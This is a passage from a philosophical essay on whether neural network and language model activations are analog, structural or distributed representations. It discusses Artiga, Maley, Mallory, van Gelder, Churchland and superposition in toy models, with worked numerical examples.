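In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. Maley gives this layout as a simple example of structural representation. Artiga gives a reason to doubt this in *Understanding Structural Representations*. Cells that respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field are likely to develop strong connections, which use less energy when the cells are close together. If that is the only reason for the layout, you could in principle move the cells around, keeping what each one responds to and which cells it feeds, and vision would work just as well. An anatomist could still use the layout as a map, but the brain wouldn't be using it that way.

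Artiga doesn't claim to know that the wiring hypothesis is true, only that finding a map in the brain doesn't settle whether the brain uses it. He describes a test in which we strengthen or weaken the match between relations while each vehicle keeps its own content. We have evidence of use if strengthening the match makes the system more successful and weakening it makes the system less successful. For example, a cell in a cricket's ear might fire 50 times as fast when it detects a bat's ultrasound as when it doesn't. If we raised this ratio to 100 and the cricket could still tell the two states apart, it would escape from bats as often as before, so the cricket doesn't rely on the ratio.

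Units in an ordinary network layer are an even clearer case than V1. As we saw with the one-unit code, a programmer can shuffle the units along with their connections without changing the output, so the network doesn't use their order in the list. But it does use distances and directions in activation space. If we swap the vectors for "cool" and "hot" and leave the later weights alone, the readout becomes 4.6 for "cool" and 1.6 for "hot", and every later computation that relies on it goes wrong.

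Artiga would dispute that this shows use of a relation. His example is a light-sensitive cell whose firing rate rises with the brightness of the light. We could describe the cell with a list that gives each rate, the brightness it corresponds to and its effects on other cells. The list doesn't include relations between rates, and Artiga says we could change those relations as long as each rate still corresponded to one brightness. But we would also have to change the rates' effects on other cells. For example, if another cell adds the rates of two such cells, reassigning the rates to different brightnesses would make the total wrong. Artiga's list shows that nothing compares the rates, which is also what Shea concludes about the bee dance, but it doesn't show that the order of the rates makes no difference.

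He also shows how many things "exploiting a structure" can mean. The table below gives his progressively stricter conditions, with examples mostly from animals.

| What the system must do | Example that passes | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Use each vehicle's match with its content | Cricket cell that detects ultrasound | Colours of neurons |
| Use the match between relations | Bee's learned link between yellow and nectar | Cricket cell |
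| Have a component that responds to the relation | Neurons that detect when two others fire in step | Bee's learned link |
| Perform varied mathematical operations on the vehicles | Animal comparing its view with a stored snapshot to find food | Neurons that detect firing in step |
| Do so without current input | Rat planning a route | Animal comparing its view with a snapshot |

The third row concerns a theory of perception in which two neurons that fire in step indicate that the properties they represent, such as yellow and round, belong to the same object. Other neurons respond to the timing, so part of the brain is sensitive to this relation.

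Artiga doubts that the features in the stricter rows form a natural kind, because something can have some of them without the others. A body clock, for example, may be a simple detector, yet it keeps time for days without light from outside. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that exploited structure makes something a representation. It matters less for the question of format, where we can just say which condition a network meets.

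### Is a map a complicated thermometer?

Maley's account doesn't require a system to use the structure of its representations. He makes no claim about how a system represents things and says that all that matters is "that the relevant relationship is in place". A representation's format is therefore separate from the computations performed on it. For example, a liquid thermometer is still analog when nobody reads it.

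This separation lets Maley treat maps and photographs as analog representations with more dimensions. In a thermometer, one magnitude varies with another. In a greyscale photograph, positions across and up the paper correspond to positions in the scene, and the grey level at each position varies with the brightness there. Because the photograph applies the same principle in several dimensions, Maley sees nothing left for a separate category of structural representation to explain.

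Mallory replies that the number of dimensions doesn't matter, because adding dimensions to a medium may not add any operation that uses them. Structural representation occurs only when computations act directly on relations among vehicles, so an analog layout alone is not enough. For example, the distances between dots on a map of Europe match the distances between the cities. A traveller planning a trip from Paris to Berlin uses those distances, but someone who only checks whether the map has a dot for each city does not.

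This dispute is partly verbal. Maley classifies a representation by the mapping from contents to vehicles, which is the same for every user, while Mallory classifies it partly by what the user does, which can vary. Use still matters to Maley's account, though, because he classifies only things that are already representations. If a probe finds a direction that no later layer responds to, we have little reason to call position along it a vehicle, and Maley's definition then has nothing to classify.

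There is good reason to treat comparing two vehicles as its own category, since a system with access to both readings can do things that a system limited to one at a time can't. If two thermometers hang on the same wall, someone who reads each in turn and writes down the temperature uses two heights, while someone who looks to see which column is taller uses a relation between the heights. Maley is right that the same mapping makes both uses possible. But finding the mapping doesn't show that the system makes the comparison, and using "analog" for both would make it unclear which of them a researcher has found.

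### Labels, directions and comparisons in a transformer

Mallory thinks a transformer has several kinds of vehicle in several formats. Some tokenisation methods are nominal, as we saw with token indices. Features encoded as directions can be analog, since position along a direction may vary with a quantity such as temperature. Attention heads, which compare the vectors of different tokens, can support structural representation because they let later operations use information in the relations between vectors.

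The comparison in an attention head is

score = (A x) · (B y)

where x and y are the vectors of two tokens, and A and B are grids of learned weights. Mallory describes the relation as a distance, which is only roughly right. The squared distance between two vectors p and q is |p|² + |q|² − 2 p · q, so the dot product follows distance only if the lengths stay the same. In the earlier toy example, the vector for "warm", (2, 1, 3), has a dot product of 8 with the vector for "bath", (1, 0, 2). Tripling the "bath" vector raises the dot product to 24, although the distance between the two vectors grows from about 1.7 to 3.3. And because A and B differ, the score from "warm" to "bath" need not equal the score from "bath" to "warm", whereas a distance is the same both ways.

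This doesn't undermine Mallory's argument, since a structural representation can use any relation. In "The bath is warm", a high score might represent that "warm" describes the bath. But this is structural representation only if the score represents something, and a head might compute a relation just for bookkeeping, such as finding the previous token.

An attention head also compares only the vectors that the current input produces. "I am 37" produces a vector for 37 but none for 38, so no head uses the relation between them, just as bees don't use the relation between two dances. "Is 37 more than 38?" produces both vectors, and some head could compare them. So the same family of vectors could be merely organized for one prompt and part of a structural representation for another.

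Shea describes a similar mixture within single vectors. He thinks activation patterns in neural networks are usually organized, but they would be symbols if later layers divided the activation space into, say, ten regions and treated every point in a region alike. Later layers might instead use both the region and the position within it. For example, the region could represent an animal's category, and position along some direction inside it could represent the animal's size. The regions themselves could also be ordered. If regions for different people were arranged by how dominant each person seems, the vector would be a label for the person and an amount for their dominance.

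### Can a recurrent network compare vectors?

Before transformers, many language models were recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a single activation vector called the hidden state. Mallory claims that these networks don't have the kind of structural representation that attention provides. They compress what they have read into the hidden state, and they have no operation, such as a dot product, for computing relations between embeddings.

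Taken literally, the claim about dot products is false. A simple recurrent network updates its hidden state h with the rule

hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ)

where xₜ is the embedding of the current token, W and U are grids of weights, and f is a simple function applied to each entry. Every entry of W hₜ₋₁ is a dot product between the old hidden state and a row of weights. So is any linear readout.

Mallory could answer that these operations compare an activation vector with fixed weights, while attention compares two activation vectors that both depend on the input. This architectural difference is real, but it doesn't establish that recurrent networks lack structural representation, because Mallory accepts that weights can have content too. To predict the next word, a recurrent language model typically takes the dot product of its hidden state with a row of weights for each word in the vocabulary.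 If the row for "hot" represents something about that word, the model computes a relation between two vehicles.

A hidden state can also hold two vehicles at once. Suppose a network has read that the bath is warm and the pool is hot, and one unit holds the readout for the bath, 3.6, while another holds the readout for the pool, 4.6. A later unit with weights of −1 and 1 outputs their difference, 1. The positive sign represents that the pool is hotter, and the network has found this from a relation between two parts of its state. Dot products between parts of the state take more work, but they are possible too, because

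ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4

and enough units can approximate squaring. Place cells are another reason for doubt, since they excite each other much as the units of a recurrent network do.

Attention therefore makes comparison easier, but it is not the only way to compare items. A single set of attention weights can compare any two tokens, wherever they occur, whereas a recurrent network has to learn to keep the relevant items apart in one vector. This supports Mallory's claim that attention makes more content accessible, but not the general claim that recurrent networks cannot have structural representations.

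A finding that Williams mentions shows why we should separate the question of whether a network's states have structure from the question of whether the network uses it. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues took word vectors from a recurrent language model, subtracted "man" from "king", added "woman" and got roughly the vector for "queen". The vectors had a systematic geometry even though the model had no attention mechanism. But the researchers did the arithmetic themselves, and their success doesn't show whether the network ever did anything similar.

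### Formats defined by operations

Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo tie format to computation more closely than Mallory does. They identify a representational format with a computational profile, which consists of the values that vehicles can take and how they constrain each other. They compare this to how an action figure moves. Some figures have arms that stop only at fixed positions, and on some, moving one leg moves the other.

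In their account of place cells, the values are the firing rates that later processes can tell apart, and the limits are how each cell's activity affects the likely activity of others. They describe the result as a partly connected array with an element of chance. They think the comparison with a map is misleading because cells for neighbouring places aren't next to each other in the brain, and because the system also seems to handle non-spatial tasks. Its format would be the same whether it represented places or relations among abstract concepts.

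This account explains which computations are possible, but it can't replace the mirroring criterion. An ordinary thermometer and the jumbled one can take the same heights, with the same limits on how those heights vary, so they have the same profile and differ only in which height stands for which temperature. Likewise, reassigning a network's number vectors so that the one for 37 stood for 92 would leave the available values unchanged but destroy their order. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo could accept this, since they want a notion of format that helps explain how a system works.

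Klein also defines formats by operations and what those operations leave unchanged. A list has an order but a set does not, so sorting a set makes no sense. Klein calls formats without order sublinear, formats like lists linear, and formats with more structure, such as trees, supralinear. He argues that human language depends on supralinear formats and that transformers support linear ones at best.

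His argument starts from what happens when we reorder the tokens. In a transformer where every token can attend to every other, and which has no information about position,

T(PX) = P T(X)

where X is the list of token vectors, T is the transformer and P reorders the list. Reordering the input only reorders the output, so "cats eat fish and" and "fish eat cats and" would get the same continuation. Real models avoid this by adding information about position to the input. Klein takes the need for this addition as a sign that the basic operations treat the tokens as an unordered collection.

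Most models that generate text also have a mask that stops tokens from attending to later ones. Klein compares "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second, but the words that show this come later, so the vectors at "fish" are the same in both. Since the model can't go back and revise them, Klein doubts that it can build a tree in which later words change the role of earlier ones.

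However, a later vector can record what an earlier one lacks. At "giant", the model can attend back to "fish" and record in the new vector what role "fish" plays. Klein acknowledges that a tree could survive this way if later vectors carried the structure of everything so far, but he sees no obvious mechanism for it. Attention that copies information forward into vectors with thousands of entries seems a possible mechanism, but whether trained models use it this way is an empirical question. Klein has archived the paper as a draft he is "not entirely happy with", though he stands by its general argument.

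Even if Klein is right, his conclusion has little bearing on whether activations are analog. He uses "linear" to mean ordered like a list, which has nothing to do with linear readouts. He classes a single decimal number as sublinear, so a perfect thermometer reading would be sublinear too. A transformer could support at most linear formats in Klein's sense and still hold many representations that are analog in Maley's sense.

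### What could a system confined to text exploit?

Many matches between language models and the world have a rival explanation. Suppose a model's vectors for colour words are close together when the colours look alike. People also use words for similar colours in similar ways, so the vectors may match both the colours and the statistics of text. Williams points out that the model might be using only the match with text, which would make the match with the colours a side effect.

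Which match explains a model's success depends on what counts as success, and Williams looks to the model's training to decide that. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token, so it rewards probable continuations whether or not they are true. Later training often uses ratings from people, who prefer helpful and honest answers. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but most people haven't heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" succeeds at predicting what people write but fails at naming the capital.

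A model with only pre-training might still use a match with the world to make its predictions. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the correct capital and adjust its answer, or it could rely on patterns of words throughout. Williams proposes changing the model's vectors to fit either the real relation between countries and capitals or the statistics of text more closely, and comparing how each change affects the model's success. The real relation and the statistics can differ, because "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, Canberra.

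Williams concludes that a system confined to text could in principle represent the real world, but that we don't yet have the evidence to say when this happens. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) are more confident, arguing in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet key conditions of structural theories and several others. The restriction to text also applies to fewer systems than it used to. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models increasingly handle other kinds of input, use tools and undergo further training after pre-training.

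The answer determines what we should compare the vectors with when we test for analog format. If the vectors for cities represent how people write about the cities rather than where the cities are, a poor match with distances in kilometres wouldn't be evidence against an analog format.

### Testing for use by changing activations

In the experiments on singular and plural subjects, researchers erased information to test whether the network used it. They can also change the information by a chosen amount. In the invented network, the vector for "warm" is (2, 1, 3), and its readout along (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 3.6. Adding half of that direction to the vector gives (2.3, 1, 3.4) and raises the readout to 4.1. As a control, the experimenter can make an equally large change in a direction that shouldn't matter. For example, changing the original vector to (2, 1.5, 3) leaves the readout at 3.6. If the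 model's answers change in the first case but not in the second, the readout direction has a causal role.

This doesn't yet show that the network treats the readout as an amount. A network that used regions of activation space as labels would also change its answer if the push carried the vector into another region. Making the same push from many starting points gives better evidence. If the readout works as an amount, the push should make the model describe cool, warm and hot baths all as somewhat hotter. If the regions work as labels, the same push might leave one answer unchanged and turn another into something unrelated. In a study that Williams discusses, Merullo and colleagues found a uniform effect of roughly this kind. Adding one vector often moved a model's answer from a country towards its capital.

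The experimenter also has to choose the question carefully. If the model can answer only "safe" or "too hot", its answer must switch abruptly at some point, even if the readout varies smoothly. Asking for a temperature, or measuring the probability of each answer, avoids this.

Testing whether a network uses a relation requires two vehicles. Suppose the model has to output which is hotter, a bath with a readout of 3.6 or a pool with a readout of 4.6. Adding 2 to both readouts doesn't change their difference, so the model should still output "the pool". Adding 2 only to the bath's readout raises it to 5.6, so the answer should change. If both predictions hold across many pairs, the model is probably responding to the difference. In a transformer, an experimenter can also separate the relation from the vectors it relates by changing the attention score between two tokens directly and leaving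 both vectors as they are.

Most interventions change both the relations between vectors and the individual vectors. Williams describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues pushed models' activations for cities away from the positions that fitted the cities' coordinates. The models then got worse at naming the country each city is in. But moving the vector for Tokyo changes its distances from other cities' vectors and also makes it less recognisable as the vector for Tokyo. Either change could explain the worse answers. Williams adds that the researchers didn't try the same with rival structures, such as patterns in how people use the names. They also scored the models on geographical truth, although these models had only learned to predict text.

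Negative results are also hard to interpret. If changing a direction has no effect, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. A large change can have a misleading effect, because it can push a vector to a point that no real input would produce, and the network's behavior there may tell us little about how it normally works.

Some philosophers think that even a successful intervention doesn't show that a state represents anything. John Krakauer and William Ramsey direct this objection at claims about the brain, in an argument that Sprevak and Fallon summarise. We could explain the same results by calling the state a causal mediator, something that passes on the effect of an input to an output. Krakauer and Ramsey want evidence about how higher-level operations use the state. For the bath and the pool, this would mean finding the operation that takes in both readouts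 and tracing what the network does with the result.

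## Do distributed encodings meet the criteria?

In the bath and pool example, one unit represented the bath's temperature and another represented the pool's. Trained networks usually use distributed encoding instead, in which each content is spread across many units and each unit helps to represent many contents. Philosophers disagree about how to classify these encodings. Some hold that they are a distinct kind of representation, unlike both sentences and pictures. Others hold that they are analog because similarities among a network's states mirror similarities among the things it represents.

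### Sharing the same resources

In the 1980s, many neural network researchers called their approach parallel distributed processing, or PDP, but they used "distributed" in several ways. Timothy van Gelder tried to distinguish them in "What Is the 'D' in 'PDP'?" (1991). In one sense, a representation is distributed if it takes many units to represent one item. In another, called coarse coding, each unit responds to a wide range of things and the ranges overlap. For example, if one unit responds to temperatures from 0 to 20 °C and another to temperatures from 15 to 35 °C, a response from both means the temperature is between 15 and 20 °C. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, neither sense sets neural networks apart from older models of the mind, because a mental image may also take up many neurons, and overlapping circles in a Venn diagram narrow down a location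 just as coarse coding does.

Van Gelder therefore proposed a stronger condition, superposition. Two contents are superposed if their representations use the same resources, such as the same units or weights. This is broader than the more recent use of "superposition" for encoding more features than there are dimensions. In his thesis, *Distributed Representation*, van Gelder describes the result as many contents represented at once by a single point in a space of representations.

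A network with two inputs and one output is enough to test the definition. Suppose it has to output 5 for the input (1, 1) and 1 for the input (1, −1). Weights of 3 and 2 work, because 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 − 2 = 1. The two associations are fully superposed, since neither weight stores either association on its own and changing the 3 to a 4 would make both outputs wrong.

Activation vectors can be superposed too. In the rotated fruit network, both units vary with both fruits, although apples and pears have separate directions. LibreTexts notes that the degree of superposition depends on how we define and measure the resources. Apples and pears share all their resources if we count units, but none if we count directions.

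The weights can be divided in the same way, since (3, 2) is the sum of (2.5, 2.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The first pair gives 5 for (1, 1) and 0 for (1, −1), while the second gives 0 and 1. So each association has its own part of the weights, although we can't find that part by looking at one weight at a time.

Whether the contents share resources at the same time also matters. Van Gelder includes the case of different items stored as patterns over the same units, which could mean that a layer represents a cat now and a dog later. A liquid thermometer likewise uses one column to represent 70 degrees in the morning and 71 in the afternoon, and it is a standard example of analog representation, so sharing over time is no reason to deny that an encoding is analog. Sharing at a single moment does prevent us from giving each unit its own content, but van Gelder's definition doesn't restrict how the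 vector for one bowl relates to the vector for another.

### A third kind of representation?

In "Representational Genera" (1991), John Haugeland asked whether distributed representation is a basic kind, or genus, alongside logical representations such as sentences and iconic ones such as pictures. He distinguished genera by their contents, meaning by "content" the thing represented, as the representation presents it. On his view, a sentence and a picture have different contents. Most philosophers, as Martin Roth explains in *Haugeland on Representational Genera*, assumed that the two could have the same content and differ only in how they represented it.

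Haugeland compared the sentence "The Earth is round" with a silhouette of the Earth against a bright background. The sentence picks out a particular object and one of its properties, which he called absolute elements. The silhouette represents only a pattern of light and dark from some viewpoint, made up of relative elements. If the Earth were transparent, the sentence would still be true but the silhouette would be wrong.

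Haugeland concluded that translating between genera takes background knowledge. If you photograph a written description of a crime scene, you get a record of the writing, not a picture of the scene. To draw the scene, you would have to fill in details the description leaves out, using what you know about rooms, furniture and people.

Haugeland suggests that representational genera differ in their contents. If so, a representation is distributed because of the kind of thing it represents, not because of how many units encode it. *Distributed vs. local representation* uses this suggestion as a reason to doubt definitions like van Gelder's, which depend on how contents correspond to resources.

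The two approaches give different results for the fruit network. Rotating its vectors makes the encoding distributed by van Gelder's definition. But the rotation is a fixed calculation that uses no information about fruit, and it can be reversed without loss. The original and rotated vectors for a bowl represent it as having the same contents, so the genus can't have changed on Haugeland's approach. The weights of a trained network are perhaps better candidates for a third genus, because knowing how to recognise a face is hard to write down as a list of facts or draw as a pattern.

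A commenter on Roth's post replied that if "content" means the object a representation refers to, a picture and a sentence can have the same content and differ only in how they present it. We don't need to settle this to classify a network's format. Distributed representations could be analog even if they were a third genus, because the mirroring view is about how vehicles vary with their contents, whatever those contents are.

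### Similar colours, similar states

O'Brien and Opie (2005), in *How do connectionist networks compute?*, argue that networks compute by resemblance. They distinguish digital computers, whose symbols don't resemble what they represent, from analog computers, whose internal models do. They appeal to second-order resemblance, a looser version of Shepard's second-order isomorphism, because brains and networks can't resemble the world by sharing its physical properties. For example, nothing in a brain turns yellow when the brain represents a lemon.

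Their main example is a colour network designed by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell. Its inputs are the reflectance spectra of coloured cards, which show how much light each card reflects at each wavelength. Each spectrum runs from 400 to 700 nanometres in steps of 5, giving 61 numbers, one for each input unit. The network also has three units in a middle or "hidden" layer, and five output units for red, green, blue, yellow and purple. After training on 523 spectra, it put more than 90 per cent of them in the right category.

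O'Brien and Opie trained their own networks on the same data. Because the hidden layer has only three units, they could plot its activation vectors as points in three-dimensional space. The points for each colour fell in their own region, and flat planes could separate the regions. They also hold that distances between the points correspond to similarities and differences among the spectra. If they are right, the hidden layer is analog by their standard, whether or not any single unit stands for part of a colour.

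Some of this resemblance does not depend on training. A hidden unit's activation changes smoothly with its inputs, so two nearly identical spectra will produce nearly identical activations even in an untrained network. Showing that training produced the match would require comparing the trained network with an untrained one. A simpler interpretation is also possible, in which the network uses the five regions as labels. Its task requires it to distinguish red from purple but not dark red from bright red, so the distances within the red region might have no effect on its answers.

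O'Brien and Opie argue that resemblance among the hidden activations doesn't explain how the network produced them from the spectra, because the activations result from the weights. They therefore looked for resemblance in the weights. They trained 20 networks on the colour task and compared the weights into the hidden layer for all 190 pairs. The correlations were scattered around an average of zero, so networks that did the same job had no simple similarity in their weights.

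They then trained networks on a smaller set, with about 25 spectra each for red, green and blue, and plotted the 61 weights leading into each hidden unit. In a typical network, each of the three hidden units had weights shaped roughly like the average spectrum of a different color. Each unit therefore works as a filter. With just three wavelengths, ordered from blue to red, the red unit's weights might be (0.1, 0.2, 0.9). A reddish spectrum of (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) would then give a weighted total of 0.78, and a bluish one of (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) would give 0.30.

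This is good evidence that the weights in that network mirror something about colours. But it is a poor test of distributed encoding, because the network had three hidden units for three colours and each unit specialised in one colour.

### Comparing networks that have different units

Paul Churchland gave the geometry of activation space an even larger role. In his state-space semantics, a state's content depends on where it lies in activation space relative to the network's other states. According to Townsend's *Representation in Neural Networks* (2023), Churchland thinks relations among a trained network's states reflect relations among aspects of its task, and that the network behaves appropriately because its processing is sensitive to those relations.

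Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in their book *Holism* (1992) that this gives us no way to compare two networks. A position is defined only relative to axes, and each axis of an activation space is one unit. If one network has three hidden units and another has ten, their vectors for red lie in different spaces, so the distance between them is undefined. Even if the networks had equal numbers of units, we would still need to know which unit in one corresponds to which in the other. We could match units that represent the same property, but that would assume sameness of content, which Churchland was trying to do without.

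Laakso and Cottrell answered by comparing the distances between vectors within each network, as in representational similarity analysis. Suppose network A has two hidden units and gives red, orange and blue the vectors (1, 1), (2, 1) and (5, 4). Network B has three hidden units and gives them the vectors (1, 1, 1), (3, 2, 3) and (12, 11, 3). The table gives the distances.

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
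|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 1 | 3 |
| Orange and blue | 4.24 | 12.73 |
| Red and blue | 5 | 15 |

Every distance in B is three times the matching distance in A, so the correlation between the two lists is 1. The networks arrange the colours in the same shape at different scales, although no unit in one corresponds to a unit in the other.

In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell trained several networks on the same categorisation task and compared them with this method. The networks developed similar hidden-layer representations even though they differed in input encoding and number of hidden units. For the colour task, the comparison can use 136,503 distances per network, one for each pair of the 523 spectra. Churchland used their work in a 1998 reply to Fodor and Lepore. Neuroscientists face much the same obstacle when they compare a model with a brain, because they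 don't know which unit corresponds to which recording site. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) therefore proposed comparing patterns of similarity.

Laakso and Cottrell showed that networks with different units can still be compared, but their method doesn't reveal what any vector is about. To pair up the vectors, we need to know which input produced each one, and we may not be able to work that out from the distances alone. For example, if the vectors for red, green and blue were all equally far apart, swapping red with green would leave every distance unchanged. Different processing can also produce similar distances, and Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that researchers who rely on distances may draw wrong conclusions about mechanisms.

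The reply did not satisfy Fodor and Lepore either. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), they argued that similarity of content can't replace sameness of content, even if we can measure it. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only in a coma. Similarity also isn't transitive. "Cat" is similar in meaning to "leopard" because cats and leopards are both felines, and leopards are similar to explosions because both are dangerous, but cats are not much like explosions. Any two things are similar in some respect, and they argue that a theory has to say which respect matters.

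These are objections to a theory of what gives states their content. To assess a claim about format, we can take the contents as given and check whether the vectors mirror relations among them. Another of Fodor and Lepore's examples does bear on format. A landscape with a tiger in it may look almost the same as one without, but an animal needs to treat them differently. A network trained to spot tigers would probably represent the two scenes with vectors that are far apart. The distance between the vectors would then not match how similar the scenes look, though it might closely match how much they differ in danger.

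### Word embeddings as icons

Word2Vec, a 2013 algorithm, gives each word in its vocabulary a single vector. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory recently argued that these vectors are icons in the philosopher Ruth Millikan's sense. Such icons belong to families in which transforming the representation corresponds to transforming what it represents. For example, turning a honeybee's dance by 40 degrees turns the direction it indicates for the nectar by 40 degrees. An icon in this sense doesn't need parts that represent parts of the thing it represents.

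Mallory uses a theory on which a representation's content depends on the systems that consume it, and concludes that word embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear. This makes the claim about transformations easier to evaluate. In one version of Word2Vec, every word has a vector v, and also a second vector u for when it appears as a neighbour of another word. The model's probability of finding the neighbour c near the word w is proportional to

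exp(v_w · u_c)

Adding a step t to v_w therefore multiplies the odds of c against another neighbour d by

exp(t · (u_c − u_d))

This factor is the same for every word w. If t is the step from "France" to "Paris", and t · (u_c − u_d) is 1.6 when c is "mayor" and d is "the", then adding t makes "mayor" about five times as likely relative to "the", whether we add it to "France" or to "Italy". The formula therefore guarantees that transformations of the vectors correspond to transformations of the predicted contexts. Training has to make the predictions fit how people really use the words. If it does, Millikan's condition is met for contents about word use.

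It is a further claim that steps between vectors match relations in the world, such as the relation between a country and its capital. An exact match would require

v(capital of x) = v(x) + t

for every country x, with the same t each time. Researchers often test this with analogy questions like the one about "king" and "queen". To find Italy's capital, for example, they look for the vector nearest to v(Italy) + v(Paris) − v(France). The invented vectors below show how this test can mislead.

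| Country | Capital | Step from country to capital |
|---|---|---|
| France (1, 1) | Paris (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Italy (1, 6) | Rome (3, 7) | (2, 1) |
| Germany (6, 2) | Berlin (8, 1) | (2, −1) |

Adding the French step to Italy gives (2, 6). The nearest vector is Italy's own, at a distance of 1, while Rome's is 1.41 away. Researchers usually exclude the three words in the question, so they would take "Rome" as the model's answer and mark it correct. With this exclusion, the model correctly answers all six questions that can be formed from these countries, compared with only four without it. Yet the steps are far from equal. The Italian step is more than twice as long as the French one and points about 53 degrees away from the German one.

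The steps contribute little to the correct answers here, because each capital is the closest word to its country. Always choosing the country's nearest neighbour would also get every question right. A better test would compare the steps with each other and check whether the analogy method does better than this rule.

The test can also fail where a real correspondence exists, because adding a fixed step t can match only certain relations. If adding t turned "hot" into "cold" and also "cold" into "hot", 2t would be zero and the two words would have the same vector. Similarly, if adding t led from both France and Italy to Europe, France and Italy would have the same vector. Other operations could still match these relations. For example, reversing the sign of one coordinate could swap opposites, and setting some coordinates to zero could turn each country's vector into its continent's. A poor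 score on analogies therefore counts against equal steps, but not against every systematic correspondence between vectors and the world.

If the steps were equal, the vectors would meet the homomorphism criterion for the relation between a country and its capital. They still wouldn't count as analog under Maley's definition, because being the capital of a country isn't a quantity.

### The same units with and without a matching geometry

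Distributed encodings can differ completely in whether they preserve relations. Suppose a network with 50 units has to represent bowls of fruit, and we draw two random lists of 50 numbers, w for apples and z for pears. A bowl with a apples and p pears gets the vector

a w + p z

Every unit now depends on both counts, so no one can work out the number of apples from one unit without knowing the number of pears. But one more apple always adds w to the vector. If the number of pears is the same, the vectors for bowls that differ by six apples are six times as far apart as those for bowls that differ by one.

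A second network could use the same 50 units but give each bowl its own random list of values. This encoding is just as widely spread over the units, but the distances between lists don't grow with the difference in the number of apples. Single units fail the parts principle in both networks, but only the first network preserves relations among the contents, so only that one is analog on the mirroring view.

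Trained networks vary in this respect too. Townsend extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to compare the layout of categories across many small networks with different designs. The networks he trained to recognise faces differed in how they arranged the faces, and their layouts didn't necessarily follow how similar the faces look to people. Networks trained on various colour tasks developed consistent layouts that matched the relations in human judgements of colour.

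## Does superposition break the match between structure and content?

The 50-unit network that preserved relations had only two features to encode, so it had plenty of room for both. Language models may have much less room for each feature. A model might benefit from a separate feature for every person mentioned in its training text, and there are probably far more of these people than entries in its activation vectors. Many researchers think networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that aren't all at right angles. They call this superposition, in a narrower sense than van Gelder's. The rotated fruit network isn't an example of this narrower kind, because it has only two features in two dimensions.

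If two directions are at right angles, moving along one doesn't change the readout along the other. In superposition, the feature directions are not all at right angles, so one feature can change the readout for another, and two quite different sets of features can produce the same vector. This is a problem for any claim that the structure of the vectors matches the structure of what they represent.

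### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on invented data to find out when superposition occurs. Each input x is a list of n numbers, which are the strengths of n features. A strength is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into an activation vector h with only m entries, then tries to reconstruct it:

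h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b) = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)

W is a grid of weights in which each column gives the direction of one feature, and h is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, takes the dot product of h with each column of W. This gives one linear readout per feature. The network then adds a bias, a constant from the list b, to each readout. Finally, ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

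Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

added up over all features and inputs. Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, so mistakes about important features cost more.

Without the ReLU, the network gave right-angled directions to the m most important features and ignored the rest. An approximate formula for the loss of such a network explains why:

L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

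Here wᵢ is the column for feature i. The first sum shrinks as more features get columns of length one. The second grows whenever two columns overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. In a network without a ReLU, adding an extra feature never lowers the first sum by more than the resulting interference raises the second.

The ReLU removes some interference. If only one feature is on and its column has a negative dot product with another feature's column, the ReLU sets the other feature's readout to zero. A negative bias can remove small positive readouts in the same way. When Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features and two dimensions, how many features it encoded, and in what arrangement, depended on how often the features occurred. When the features were always on, the network encoded the two most important ones at right angles. At 80 per cent sparsity it encoded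 four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it encoded all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

### Two contents with the same vector

Each direction in the pentagon is 72 degrees from its two neighbours and 144 degrees from the other two. If every column has length one, the dot product is cos 72° = 0.309 for neighbours and cos 144° = −0.809 for the other pairs. When only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, the readouts for the five features are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. A bias of −0.309 followed by the ReLU turns these into 0.691, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Only feature 1 remains on, as it should, but its strength is 0.691 instead of 1. Trained networks make up for this with columns slightly longer than one.

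Suppose features 1 and 3 are both on at strength 1. Their directions are (1, 0) and (−0.809, 0.588), which add up to (0.191, 0.588). This is 0.618 times the direction for feature 2, (0.309, 0.951).

| Features that are on | Activation vector | Reconstructed strengths, with a bias of −0.309 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at strength 1 | (1, 0) | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 at strength 0.618 | (0.191, 0.588) | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 |
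| 1 and 3, both at strength 1 | (0.191, 0.588) | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2, both at strength 1 | (1.309, 0.951) | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| All five at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the second and third rows, two contents share one vehicle. This is worse than rounding, which confuses only neighbouring values. In the third row, the network's output omits two features that are fully on and includes one that is off.

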